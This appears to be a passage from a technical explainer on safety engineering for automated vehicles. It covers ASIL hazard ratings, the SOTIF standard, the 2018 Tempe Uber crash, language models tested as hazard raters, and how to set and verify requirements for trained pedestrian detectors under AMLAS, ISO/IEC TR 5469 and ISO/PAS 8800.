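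The scheme also rates each hazardous event separately, so it does not limit their total risk. Suppose a hazard is S3 and C3 on any motorway, and motorway driving takes up 20% of driving time. The hazard is E4 and gets ASIL D. If the team splits motorway driving into 40 narrower situations, such as "in rain, at dusk, near a junction", that each take up 0.5% of driving time, each one is E2 and gets ASIL B, although the car is as dangerous as before. Even without such splitting, 500 events that each cause one accident in 100 million hours together cause one accident in 200,000 hours.

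The standard anticipates the splitting problem. It tells teams not to choose so much detail that a grade drops inappropriately, and a safety goal that covers several events takes the highest of their grades. A conscientious team would therefore keep the ASIL D. But neither rule adds up the risks of different hazards. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes to do so by multiplying exposure, crash probability and consequences for each scenario and summing over the whole operational design domain. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) bases its risk figures on each scenario's share of driving time, the rate of dangerous behaviour in it and the probability of a collision. Put together, the total risk is:

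$$R = \sum_s p_s \lambda_s c_s h_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of time spent in scenario $s$, $\lambda_s$ the rate of dangerous behaviour there, $c_s$ the probability that it causes a collision, and $h_s$ the harm. Splitting a scenario leaves $R$ unchanged. However, the team needs a figure for every rate, including the rare ones that testing can hardly measure, whereas an ASIL needs only rough classes. The team can use the ASIL to guide development and the sum to check the result against a limit on total risk (see "How much residual risk is acceptable").

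### Rating the limitations of a perception network

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied the scheme to a learned component, a network that interprets camera images for a self-driving car. They assessed five weaknesses: poor generalisation to new conditions, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs (such as pedestrians floating in the air), and lack of robustness to small or hostile changes in the image. They rated each weakness twice, once with a HARA and once with the equivalent analysis for cyberattacks.

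The security analysis rated five of its nine threat scenarios high-risk, three medium and one low. All five high-risk scenarios involved generalisation or robustness, for example a sticker that makes the network see a parked vehicle as empty road. The joint analysis also showed that some weaknesses matter more for security than for safety. Implausible outputs had a relatively low safety impact, but Pavlitska and colleagues warn that attackers could trigger them deliberately.

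Part of that difference comes from assumptions about the driver. Pavlitska and colleagues rated implausible outputs C2 because a driver might regain control, but rated poor robustness C3 because a car at level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. If they had assumed a driverless car in both cases, they would probably have rated implausible outputs C3 as well.

They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, made without incident data or a wider panel of experts. ISO 26262 rates hazardous events, but "lack of generalisation" is a property of a component that could cause many hazards in many situations. A single rating for it can help a team decide what to study first but can't replace ratings of the events. Such weaknesses also exist in a network that works as built, so they fall outside the standard's scope. Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, written for low-speed autonomous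 vehicles, does one HARA for malfunctions and a separate one for functional insufficiencies.

### Language models as raters

Rating hundreds of events takes experts a long time, so engineers have tried giving the work to language models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them in *SAFARI*, using 3,000 HARA records from car industry projects, with 1,000 held back for the test. The records cover different situations but the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models had to describe the hazard and then rate it. Each was given three solved examples, and in half of the runs it also had to write out its reasoning first.

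The main measure was macro-F1, which averages performance over all the grades so that a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. A perfect score is 1. The best score for the ASIL was 0.261, from GPT-5.5, which chose the right grade in 41.5% of cases. Another model was right in 53.3% of cases but had a lower macro-F1. A few simple rules, based on factors such as speed differences and whether a pedestrian was involved, scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability, the rules scored higher than 13 of the 18.

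In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h at a junction while a pedestrian crossed 33 metres ahead. The experts rated the event C1, which gave ASIL B, while the model's rating of C3 gave ASIL D. The experts' rating looks reasonable, because a driver would stop in about 27 metres with the reaction time and braking that Stolte and colleagues assumed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models write plausible descriptions of hazards but are weak at rating them. Calling the descriptions plausible seems generous. The models were nearly perfect at listing who was at risk, but their best score for describing the chain of events leading to harm was 0.200 out of 1. They often left out details such as a slope or a slippery road, which affect how well a driver can react.

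The experts' ratings are also open to dispute. Two engineers reviewed each record and agreed on about 90% of the ratings, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Two teams working from scratch might agree less often, because these engineers were reviewing existing ratings.

Rating an event too high wastes effort, but wrongly rating it QM removes it from the safety process. Overall, the nine models rated as QM 14.9% of the events that experts had graded A to C. The share rose to 41.0% when the models wrote out their reasoning. For ASIL C, the highest grade in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. An engineer who uses a model to draft a HARA should therefore check its QM ratings first, and should not treat a written justification as a sign that a rating is right.

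## Hazards that arise without a malfunction

In the previous section's motorway example, a corrupted signal made a car brake hard on a clear road. A car can also do this when all its signals are intact. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The lorry behind poses the same danger, but ISO 26262 doesn't cover this event because nothing has malfunctioned.

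ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It deals with functional insufficiencies, including gaps in the specification, such as a cruise control that follows too closely because nobody fully specified the distance it should keep, and performance limits, such as a sensor's range.

The same unwanted braking can have any of these causes. The examples are invented.

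| Cause | Why the car brakes on a clear road | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A radar chip fails and reports an object that isn't there. | ISO 26262 |
| Software defect | A programmer confuses feet with metres, so a distant car seems close. | ISO 26262 |
| Specification gap | The requirements tell the car to brake for any large stationary object ahead, and nobody thought of signs that hang over the road. | ISO 21448 |
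| Performance limit | The detector takes a sign for a car in low sun. | ISO 21448 |
| Misuse | The driver switches on a motorway function in a town, where it brakes for parked cars. | Both |

Replacing the chip fixes the hardware fault, and a reviewer can find the unit mix-up by comparing the code with its requirements, but neither step would prevent the braking in the last three rows.

### From insufficiency to harm

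A functional insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition exposes it, and several more things must then go wrong. For the road sign, the chain might run as follows:

1. The detector is poor at telling some signs from the backs of vehicles. This is the functional insufficiency.
2. The car comes over a hill and meets such a sign in low sun, which is the triggering condition.
3. The detector reports a stationary vehicle. ISO calls a wrong result from one component an output insufficiency.
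4. The car brakes hard, which is the hazardous behaviour.
5. A lorry is close behind, and this situation turns the hazard into a hazardous event.
6. The car's driver doesn't override the brakes, and the lorry driver reacts too late.
7. The collision injures someone.

Developers can break the chain at several points, for example by improving the detector or by letting the car brake hard only when a second sensor confirms the detection. With the second sensor, the weak detector becomes what ISO calls a multiple-point insufficiency, one that leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with an insufficiency elsewhere. The second sensor offers little protection if the same low sun causes errors in both sensors.

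People can contribute to harm in two ways. Switching on a motorway function in a town is direct misuse, because it can trigger the hazardous behaviour. Falling asleep while the car steers itself is indirect misuse, because it leaves nobody to correct a steering error but doesn't cause one. ISO describes a car with a cabin camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if the car steers wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and the camera fails to detect this. The standard covers misuse that developers could reasonably foresee, but not deliberate tampering.

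### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet into four areas, by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A street with a worker in a yellow jacket belongs to area 3 until somebody notices that the detector misses such workers. When a test driver sees the car fail to slow down for one, the scenario moves to area 2, although the car is no safer than before. It moves to area 1 only when the developers have changed the car and shown that it handles the scenario.

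To shrink area 2, the team lists possible insufficiencies and triggering conditions and checks how the car responds to each. If a response is unacceptable, ISO's measures include modifying the system, restricting the function, handing control to a person and guarding against misuse. Restricting the function can be quicker than building a better detector. For example, a car that stays out of roadworks will meet far fewer workers in yellow, though it must be able to recognise roadworks to avoid them.

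Teams can't write tests for the unknown hazardous scenarios in area 3, so they look for them by driving long distances, varying simulated scenarios at random and searching the design for weaknesses. Each scenario they find moves into area 2, where they can deal with it.

The aim is to make the two hazardous areas acceptably small, since eliminating every hazardous scenario is unrealistic. Each scenario is weighted by how often it occurs and how much harm it does, so one common scenario can outweigh a thousand rare ones. The hazardous areas can also grow. Retraining may worsen the car's response to a scenario in area 1, and a new kind of scooter can add scenarios to area 3 without any change to the car.

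### When the hazardous areas are small enough

The team needs an acceptance criterion to decide whether a risk is unreasonable. It can derive a number from traffic statistics, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, or use a comparison. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted push from a lane-keeping system with a gust of wind, which drivers already manage.

A validation target is the test result that the team will accept as evidence that the car meets the criterion. Suppose the criterion allows one injury from false braking per 10 million kilometres, and one in 100 false braking events injures someone. The car may then brake falsely once per 100,000 kilometres. By the same reasoning as for deaths per mile, about 300,000 kilometres without false braking would support this rate with 95% confidence. Testing the injury rate directly would take about 30 million kilometres.

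The shorter test is valid only if the one-in-100 figure is right and the test roads resemble the roads the car will use. In dense traffic, more false brakings will end in a collision. ISO therefore notes that validation targets depend on the market and operating scenarios, and that one criterion may need several targets. Choosing the criterion is a separate problem (see "How much residual risk is acceptable").

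### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with a driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system classified the woman.

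| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
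| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane. The car plans to steer round it. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. The system recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second. |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. The system sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown. |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 39 mph. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. ISO published the first version of the SOTIF standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in January 2019, after the crash, so its categories can only be applied in hindsight.

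#### Specification gaps

The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system could predict a crossing path from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept having to restart its prediction as the woman walked towards the car's lane.

Uber had also restricted emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second for the danger to pass or the operator to act. After that, it braked hard only if it could avoid the collision altogether, and not just to make the impact less severe.

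The pause may matter less than it seems. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. It could brake at up to 7 m/s², but a limit on how quickly braking could build up meant it took 1.4 seconds to reach that level. By a rough calculation from NTSB's figures, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph under this limit, or to about 23 mph with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed. The system would have had to predict her path earlier to avoid the collision comfortably.

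#### Performance limits

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this in one passage to the missing provision for people crossing mid-block and in another to the difficulty of identifying objects, so the failure could be categorized either way. It was also a multiple-point insufficiency, because a car that stores an object's past positions can often predict its path without identifying it.

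#### Disabled protections

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

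Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a physical test was consistent with its results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

#### Human supervision

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

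In ISO's terms, the operator's distraction was indirect misuse, and Uber could have foreseen it because people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Uber's occasional checks of cabin video had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from its test cars, and nothing in the car reacted when the remaining operator looked away.

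#### A known hazard

A person crossing mid-block was a known scenario, so it belonged to area 2. Uber trained its operators for this scenario and relied on them to handle it. Operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely, and the fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. The exact sequence of changing classifications may well have been in area 3, but a team could have guarded against the collision without foreseeing that sequence.

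Uber's later changes closely match ISO's measures. It modified the system to keep an object's history, allow for people crossing mid-block and brake without the pause, and it left Volvo's protections on. It restricted testing to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car and added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. The simulation tested one scenario that the developers already knew in detail, so it provides little evidence about what was left in area 3.

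### Components that need no ASIL

A team can miss functional insufficiencies if it studies only the components that its HARA graded as critical. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm warn against this in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), arguing that a component rated QM, and so left to the ordinary quality process, can still cause a SOTIF hazard.

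One example is a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned perception component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. On a similar road that runs close to a motorway, the component wrongly locates the car on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

Unintended activation scored S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability in the HARA. The scores add up to 6, which corresponds to a QM rating. The severity and controllability scores were the same in the SOTIF analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues read ISO 21448 as requiring an evaluation of residual risk for any hazard that scores above zero on both, however rare the situation.

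The difference matters because a hardware fault occurs independently of the situation, while the situation itself can trigger an insufficiency. Suppose a driver spends 0.5% of driving time on roads beside motorways. A hardware fault that occurs once in a million hours will occur on such a road once in 200 million hours. Now suppose these roads confuse a detector that has no fault, so that it misplaces the car once in every 100 hours on them. That is once in 20,000 hours of driving, or 10,000 times as often as the hardware fault occurs there.

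Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that the risk in their example exceeds the acceptance criterion. They then derive requirements to reduce it, such as checking the car's location with several kinds of sensor. Their illustrative figures allow the component one false classification in ten hours, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 kilometres. They also mention a target of one undesired event per million kilometres. Meeting that target means that at most one false classification in 1,000 can lead to such an event. A C2 rating means only that at least 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, so the team would also have to show that most false classifications never put anyone in danger.

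A QM rating is therefore no reason to skip the SOTIF analysis, though that analysis may still find the risk acceptable.

### Whether the unknown area can shrink enough

Koopman and Widen raise a more basic objection. ISO 21448 lets developers deal with new hazards after release, but it presumes they have removed unreasonable risk by the time the vehicle first goes on sale. That may be impossible if area 3 contains thousands of very rare hazards, like those of car B in "What testing can and cannot show".

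A defender can answer that developers can release a car in stages, starting with a few cars at low speed in a small area, watching them closely, and expanding as the evidence improves. A low speed limit reduces the harm from hazards that nobody has identified, so the risk at first release could be acceptable even with much of area 3 unexplored. On this view, the standard's presumption is reasonable as long as it applies to each stage separately.

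However, a small fleet reveals hazards slowly. At car B's rate of one hazard per 100,000 miles, twenty cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would together meet about ten hazards a year. A fleet of 20,000 would meet about 10,000, revealing far more of area 3 but exposing far more people to it. Each expansion to faster roads or a new city also adds scenarios that could not occur in the earlier stage.

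UL 4600 deals with this uncertainty more openly. Koopman and Widen explain that developers may expect the risk to be acceptable at release while recognising that they could be wrong. Developers must then track safety performance indicators, which measure whether their safety claims still hold, and feed what they learn back into the design (see "The safety case before and after release").

How much evidence developers need before the first stage is still disputed, as is whether anyone can put a credible upper limit on the risk in area 3. ISO may revisit these points, since its *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) has been due for revision since October 2025. Another dispute is over how much of this learning should take place among people who never agreed to take part. The Tempe car was at an early stage of such a programme, on a fixed route with a trained operator.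 Even with a staged release, the safety of the woman crossing the road depended on the operator and the brakes.

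## Setting safety requirements for a trained model

The goal "do not hit a pedestrian" applies to a whole vehicle, but the people who train its detector need more specific targets for how far away it must find people, how quickly, and how often it may miss one. A team can derive most of these targets from the vehicle's speed, its braking ability and the limit on its risk.

### From the goal to the detector

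A hypothetical driverless shuttle travels through a town at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its camera captures ten frames a second, and a trained detector marks the people in each one.

The brakes slow the shuttle at 5 m/s², so it stops in 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. It travels another 5 metres in the half second between the camera taking a picture and the brakes responding. The detector must therefore find a person by the time they are 15 metres away. If the team wants ten frames before that point, the detector must work from 25 metres. A larger network that takes 0.2 seconds longer per frame would need another 2 metres of range.

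The team derives the detector's allowed miss rate from a limit on collisions. If the limit is one collision in 10 million hours and somebody steps in front of the shuttle once every 2,000 hours, at most one such encounter in 5,000 may end in a collision. The planner and brakes can fail too, so the team allows the detector to cause only half of these collisions. It may therefore completely miss a person in at most one encounter in 10,000.

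The team must also limit false alarms, because a detector that reported a person in every frame would miss no one but would keep the shuttle from moving. The rate in the previous section's example, one false braking per 100,000 km, is one per 100 million frames at this speed. The shuttle could wait for a second frame to confirm each detection, which would prevent many false alarms, but it would travel another metre before braking.

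The planner also needs to know where the person is. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians in their correct position from 50 metres before a crossing. They turn this into a rule that the rectangle a detector draws around a pedestrian, called a bounding box, may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

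A detector that draws no boxes satisfies this rule, so the team still needs a limit on misses. Read literally, the rule also permits boxes that are too small. If the planner judges distance by box height, a box 10% too short makes a person 50 metres away seem to be 56 metres away, and the car brakes late, while a box 10% too tall makes the person seem to be 45 metres away, and the car brakes early.

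Finally, the team decides what the shuttle does when the detector's output is uncertain. If the shuttle slows to 5 m/s in fog, it can react and stop within 5 metres, and it travels another 5 metres during ten frames, so the detector has to work from only 10 metres away. This helps only if the detector reports high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong. The National Academies call for learned components that give calibrated uncertainty, so that, for example, nine in ten detections reported with 90% confidence are correct. But a detector usually gives a confidence score only for the objects it reports, so a missed person has no score. The team therefore also needs a warning that covers the whole image, such as one for poor visibility or an unfamiliar scene.

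### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Developers often compare detectors by their accuracy on a set of test pictures, but accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. The table shows two hypothetical detectors, each tested on pictures of 10,000 people.

| People in the test pictures | Number | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farther than 25 metres | 5,000 | 480 | 400 |
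| Within 25 metres, on foot | 4,900 | 19 | 10 |
| Within 25 metres, in a wheelchair | 100 | 1 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |

Both detectors find 95% of the people. Detector B does better in the two large groups but misses nine in ten wheelchair users at the distances where the shuttle has to detect them. Most of the other misses matter little because they are of people 40 metres away, and the shuttle doesn't need to react to them yet.

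A per-frame average also doesn't show whether the detector misses the same person repeatedly. Suppose each person appears in ten frames and the detector has a 10% miss rate per frame. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing someone in all ten frames is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the errors are fully correlated, the detector finds each person either in every frame or in none, so it completely misses one person in ten.

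Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. Let $w_g$ be the share of people who belong to group $g$, and $q_g$ the chance of missing one of them in a single frame. If errors are independent within each group, the chance of missing a person in all $n$ frames is:

$$P(\text{missed in all } n \text{ frames}) = \sum_g w_g q_g^n$$

Suppose the detector always misses 1% of people, such as those in dark coats at night, and misses everyone else in 9.1% of frames. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the detector misses one person in 100 in every frame, almost all of them from the small group. A faster camera wouldn't help detect them, because the extra frames show the same dark coat. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds and never classified her as a pedestrian.

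The shuttle's limit is one complete miss in 10,000 encounters. The detector could meet this limit while missing people in nearly 40% of frames if its errors were independent from frame to frame, but in only 0.01% if they were fully correlated. The team should therefore set the limit per encounter and test the detector on sequences of frames, counting each sequence as one trial. If the sequences show different people in different places, about 30,000 without a complete miss would give 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit.

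The National Academies contrast the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of one in a billion, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for labels on single images and the second is for a whole system. If errors were independent, a classifier with a 3% error rate would have a less than one in a billion chance of mislabeling all of six frames. This calculation fails in practice, partly because errors are correlated across frames.

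Setting a limit for each group of people is harder than setting one for the total. Suppose one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair and the detector completely misses one wheelchair user in 100. This adds only one miss in 20,000 encounters, which fits within the detector's total limit of one in 10,000 but leaves wheelchair users far less safe than that limit implies. A limit on the total doesn't determine how to divide the risk fairly (see "How much residual risk is acceptable"). If the team applies the same limit to wheelchair users separately, it needs 30,000 sequences of them, and collecting these in ordinary driving would take about 6 million pedestrian encounters.

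### What software assurance loses

With hand-written software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. If the shuttle must brake for wheelchair users, a reviewer can inspect the lines that make it do so. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains why this fails for a trained model. The training data and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) take the place of the specification, and they contain no separate statements for a reviewer to trace.

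Reading the code also reveals much less about a trained model than about ordinary software, because the program that runs the network may be short and correct while the behaviour depends on millions of numbers that a reader can't interpret. According to TR 5469, engineers also can't check each protection separately, as they usually can in ordinary software, because retraining can introduce new errors.

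The third loss is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have executed. If a hand-written program has a branch for wheelchairs and no test has entered it, the coverage report shows the gap. A neural network carries out much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so testing it on one photograph of an empty street can bring coverage close to 100%, even though no test has included a person.

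Engineers can still use conventional safety methods on the software libraries and hardware that run the network. TR 5469 gives the example of C++ libraries, which engineers can review under IEC 61508.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440

TR 5469 offers a way to decide where existing standards are enough. It classifies each use of AI by usage level, which describes the AI's role in a safety-related system. The examples in this table are invented.

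| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make automated decisions | The detector triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system but cannot make automated decisions | A model diagnoses a dirty lens |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development, for functions that can (B1) or cannot (B2) make automated decisions | A tool helps engineers design the braking function |
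| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner changes how often the shuttle needs emergency braking |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | An assistant answers passengers' questions |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI. In Class I, existing functional-safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, nobody knew of suitable methods when ISO and IEC published the report. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III.

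The shuttle's detector is at level A1, so the team may use it only if they can justify placing it in Class II. The report calls for "an appropriate set of requirements" for Class II at every level from A1 to C, but leaves the team to work out what is appropriate. The team also decides between Class II and Class III, and a company that wants to sell its shuttle has a reason to choose Class II. The scheme is firmer about when a model may learn. At levels A1 to C, it allows only models that learn during development, which rules out a detector that keeps learning on the street.

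For Class II models, the report describes two ways to check safety. Engineers can try to understand the model's behaviour completely, which would turn it into Class I, or they can examine how its developers built it. The report concentrates on the second because the first is generally harder. It asks four questions about the data, which the team could apply to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van:

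1. Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, including this one?
2. Do the test data cover its reasonable variations, such as a child, a wheelchair user, rain or darkness?
3. Are there enough examples, and are they diverse enough?
4. Do the results stay the same under small changes that a person would ignore, such as slightly brighter light?

The second question produces a long list, since five properties with four values each give 1,024 combinations. The report suggests combinatorial testing, in which testers choose a smaller set that still covers the important interactions. Sixteen well-chosen combinations contain every pair of values, but they may omit a dangerous set of three, such as a child in a dark coat in the rain.

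TR 5469 gives information rather than requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to supply them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, says that Part 1 will apply alongside existing functional-safety standards. It will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI, and AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

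### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

Carmakers have a more specific document. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in series-production vehicles. It adapts ISO 26262 to AI that malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to AI that performs too poorly without malfunctioning. Hazard analysis stays with the vehicle-level standards, so a team arrives with its safety goals and then works through these tasks:

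1. Derive safety requirements for the AI system. This includes defining its possible inputs, restricting wrong outputs, and choosing metrics and thresholds.
2. Choose an architecture and development measures that can meet the requirements.
3. Specify, design, build, check and maintain the dataset.
4. Test the AI component, and then the system that contains it.
5. Analyse the safety of the AI system, partly from the test results.
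6. Collect data during operation, and validate and approve the model again after retraining.

The third task treats the dataset almost as a product. The shuttle's team might require 30,000 sequences of wheelchair users, check that the dataset contains them, and then check whether they resemble wheelchair users on real streets. The dataset also needs maintenance, because one collected before electric scooters became common would contain few people riding them.

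ISO says it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Each project must make its own argument, supported by evidence, that its AI is safe enough. A company that follows the document must therefore still justify choosing a miss rate of one in 10,000 over one in 1,000.

The document is already due for replacement. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full International Standard, and ISO moved it to the "to be revised" stage on 10 February 2026. That month, ISO (2026) listed proposals for a new Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements. On 7 October 2026, it registered Part 2 as a project for a full International Standard. According to ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, this part will apply to any AI technology, and later parts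 can add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning.

### AMLAS from requirements to deployment

AMLAS, the process that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, follows a single learned component through six stages. It is guidance, and it focuses on supervised learning that finishes before release, the kind used for most detectors. For the shuttle, the stages might go as follows:

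1. Scoping. The team decides what the detector must contribute to safety, without yet choosing a model or a metric. If a radar finds nine in ten of the people the camera misses, the detector's limit can rise from one miss in 10,000 encounters to one in 1,000.
2. Requirements. The team translates that contribution into measurable performance, such as range and miss rate, and robustness, such as steady results in rain. It then checks the translation against the original safety requirement, which should reveal problems like the boxes that are too small.
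3. Data. The team specifies and collects pictures. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, list four qualities to check: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.
4. Learning. The developers train candidate models and test them.
5. Verification. The team checks the chosen model against the requirements from the second stage.
6. Deployment. The team installs the model in the shuttle and tests it there. A detector that took 0.1 seconds per frame in the laboratory may take 0.3 on the vehicle's computer, which adds 2 metres to the stopping distance.

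The team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. If verification shows that the detector misses wheelchair users, the team may need more pictures of them, or may have to change the requirement and lower the shuttle's speed. Each stage ends with a written argument that states its assumptions and uncertainties. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency brake.

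The process depends on work that it doesn't check. Hawkins and colleagues take the acceptable level of risk as an input and explicitly assume that the team has given the detector the right safety requirements. If the hazard analysis omitted people lying in the road, a detector that misses them could still pass all six stages. The safety argument for the whole vehicle has to justify the assumption that the requirements are right (see "The safety case before and after release").

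### A failure rate or evidence of care

These documents call for two kinds of evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish them explicitly in the safety argument templates they wrote for a British defence laboratory. Their argument for a learned sensor combines confidence from real and simulated trials with confidence from how developers built and checked the sensor.

Engineers who want a failure rate can estimate one from the trials. It is practical to test the shuttle's limit of one miss in 10,000, but not aviation's one-in-a-billion targets. TR 5469 ties the amount of test data partly to the risk reduction that the hazard analysis requires, and raises the question of how much confidence the number of tests supports. Used this way, the process produces a measured rate with a stated uncertainty.

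Sceptics can reply that most of the remaining evidence shows only that the developers were careful. A review may find that the dataset is balanced, but nobody can convert that finding into a miss rate. Two teams could complete the same documents and produce detectors whose performance differs tenfold. The same objection applies to integrity levels for ordinary software.

Evidence that a team worked carefully is still useful. Michael Kindermann, who heads functional safety at a maker of industrial sensors, described the direction of TS 22440 while the committee was meeting in October 2025. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) complained of people who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and wanted them to manage requirements and versions and to prove that their concept was valid. Without version control, a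 team may not know whether the model it tested is the one in the shuttle.

The measured rate also depends on this care. Suppose the detector has no complete misses in 30,000 sequences, but the test set lacks a condition that occurs in 2% of real encounters. If the detector completely misses half of the people in that condition, it misses at least one person in 100 on the street, about 100 times the limit. More sequences from the same source would not reveal the problem, but a review comparing the data with the hazard analysis might. The methods can measure a failure rate for specified conditions, but whether those conditions match the street is mostly a matter of judgement, which evidence of care can support but not quantify.

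### Models without a detector

End-to-end driving models and vision-language-action models turn images directly into commands and don't have to draw boxes around people, so limits on box size or missed people can't be applied to them. McDermid and colleagues separate errors in understanding the surroundings from decisions that would be bad even with perfect understanding, but an end-to-end model has no visible boundary between the two. If it drives towards a child, an engineer may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect the child or detected the child and chose the wrong action.

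Tracing a failure to the training data is also difficult. The National Academies found at the end of 2024 that traceability had so far been "virtually impossible" because of the size of foundation models, the general models that many newer robots are built on. If such a model controlled a safety function, a team would struggle to justify placing it in Class II under TR 5469.

Developers of end-to-end models can reply that the goal is for the shuttle to avoid hitting people, not to draw boxes around them, and that a team can measure collisions directly. A modular design also creates its own problems. In the Tempe crash, the tracking software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever her classification changed. A model without separate classification and tracking steps might have avoided that error.

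The reply is right about the goal, but following it makes testing more expensive. The shuttle's team can replay the same 30,000 recorded sequences to every new version of its detector. An end-to-end model that brakes earlier than its predecessor would have received different pictures from that moment on, so the old recording no longer fits, and the team must repeat the encounters in a simulator or on a test track. It is also harder to define a correct steering command than to label whether a picture contains a person, because several different commands may be equally safe.

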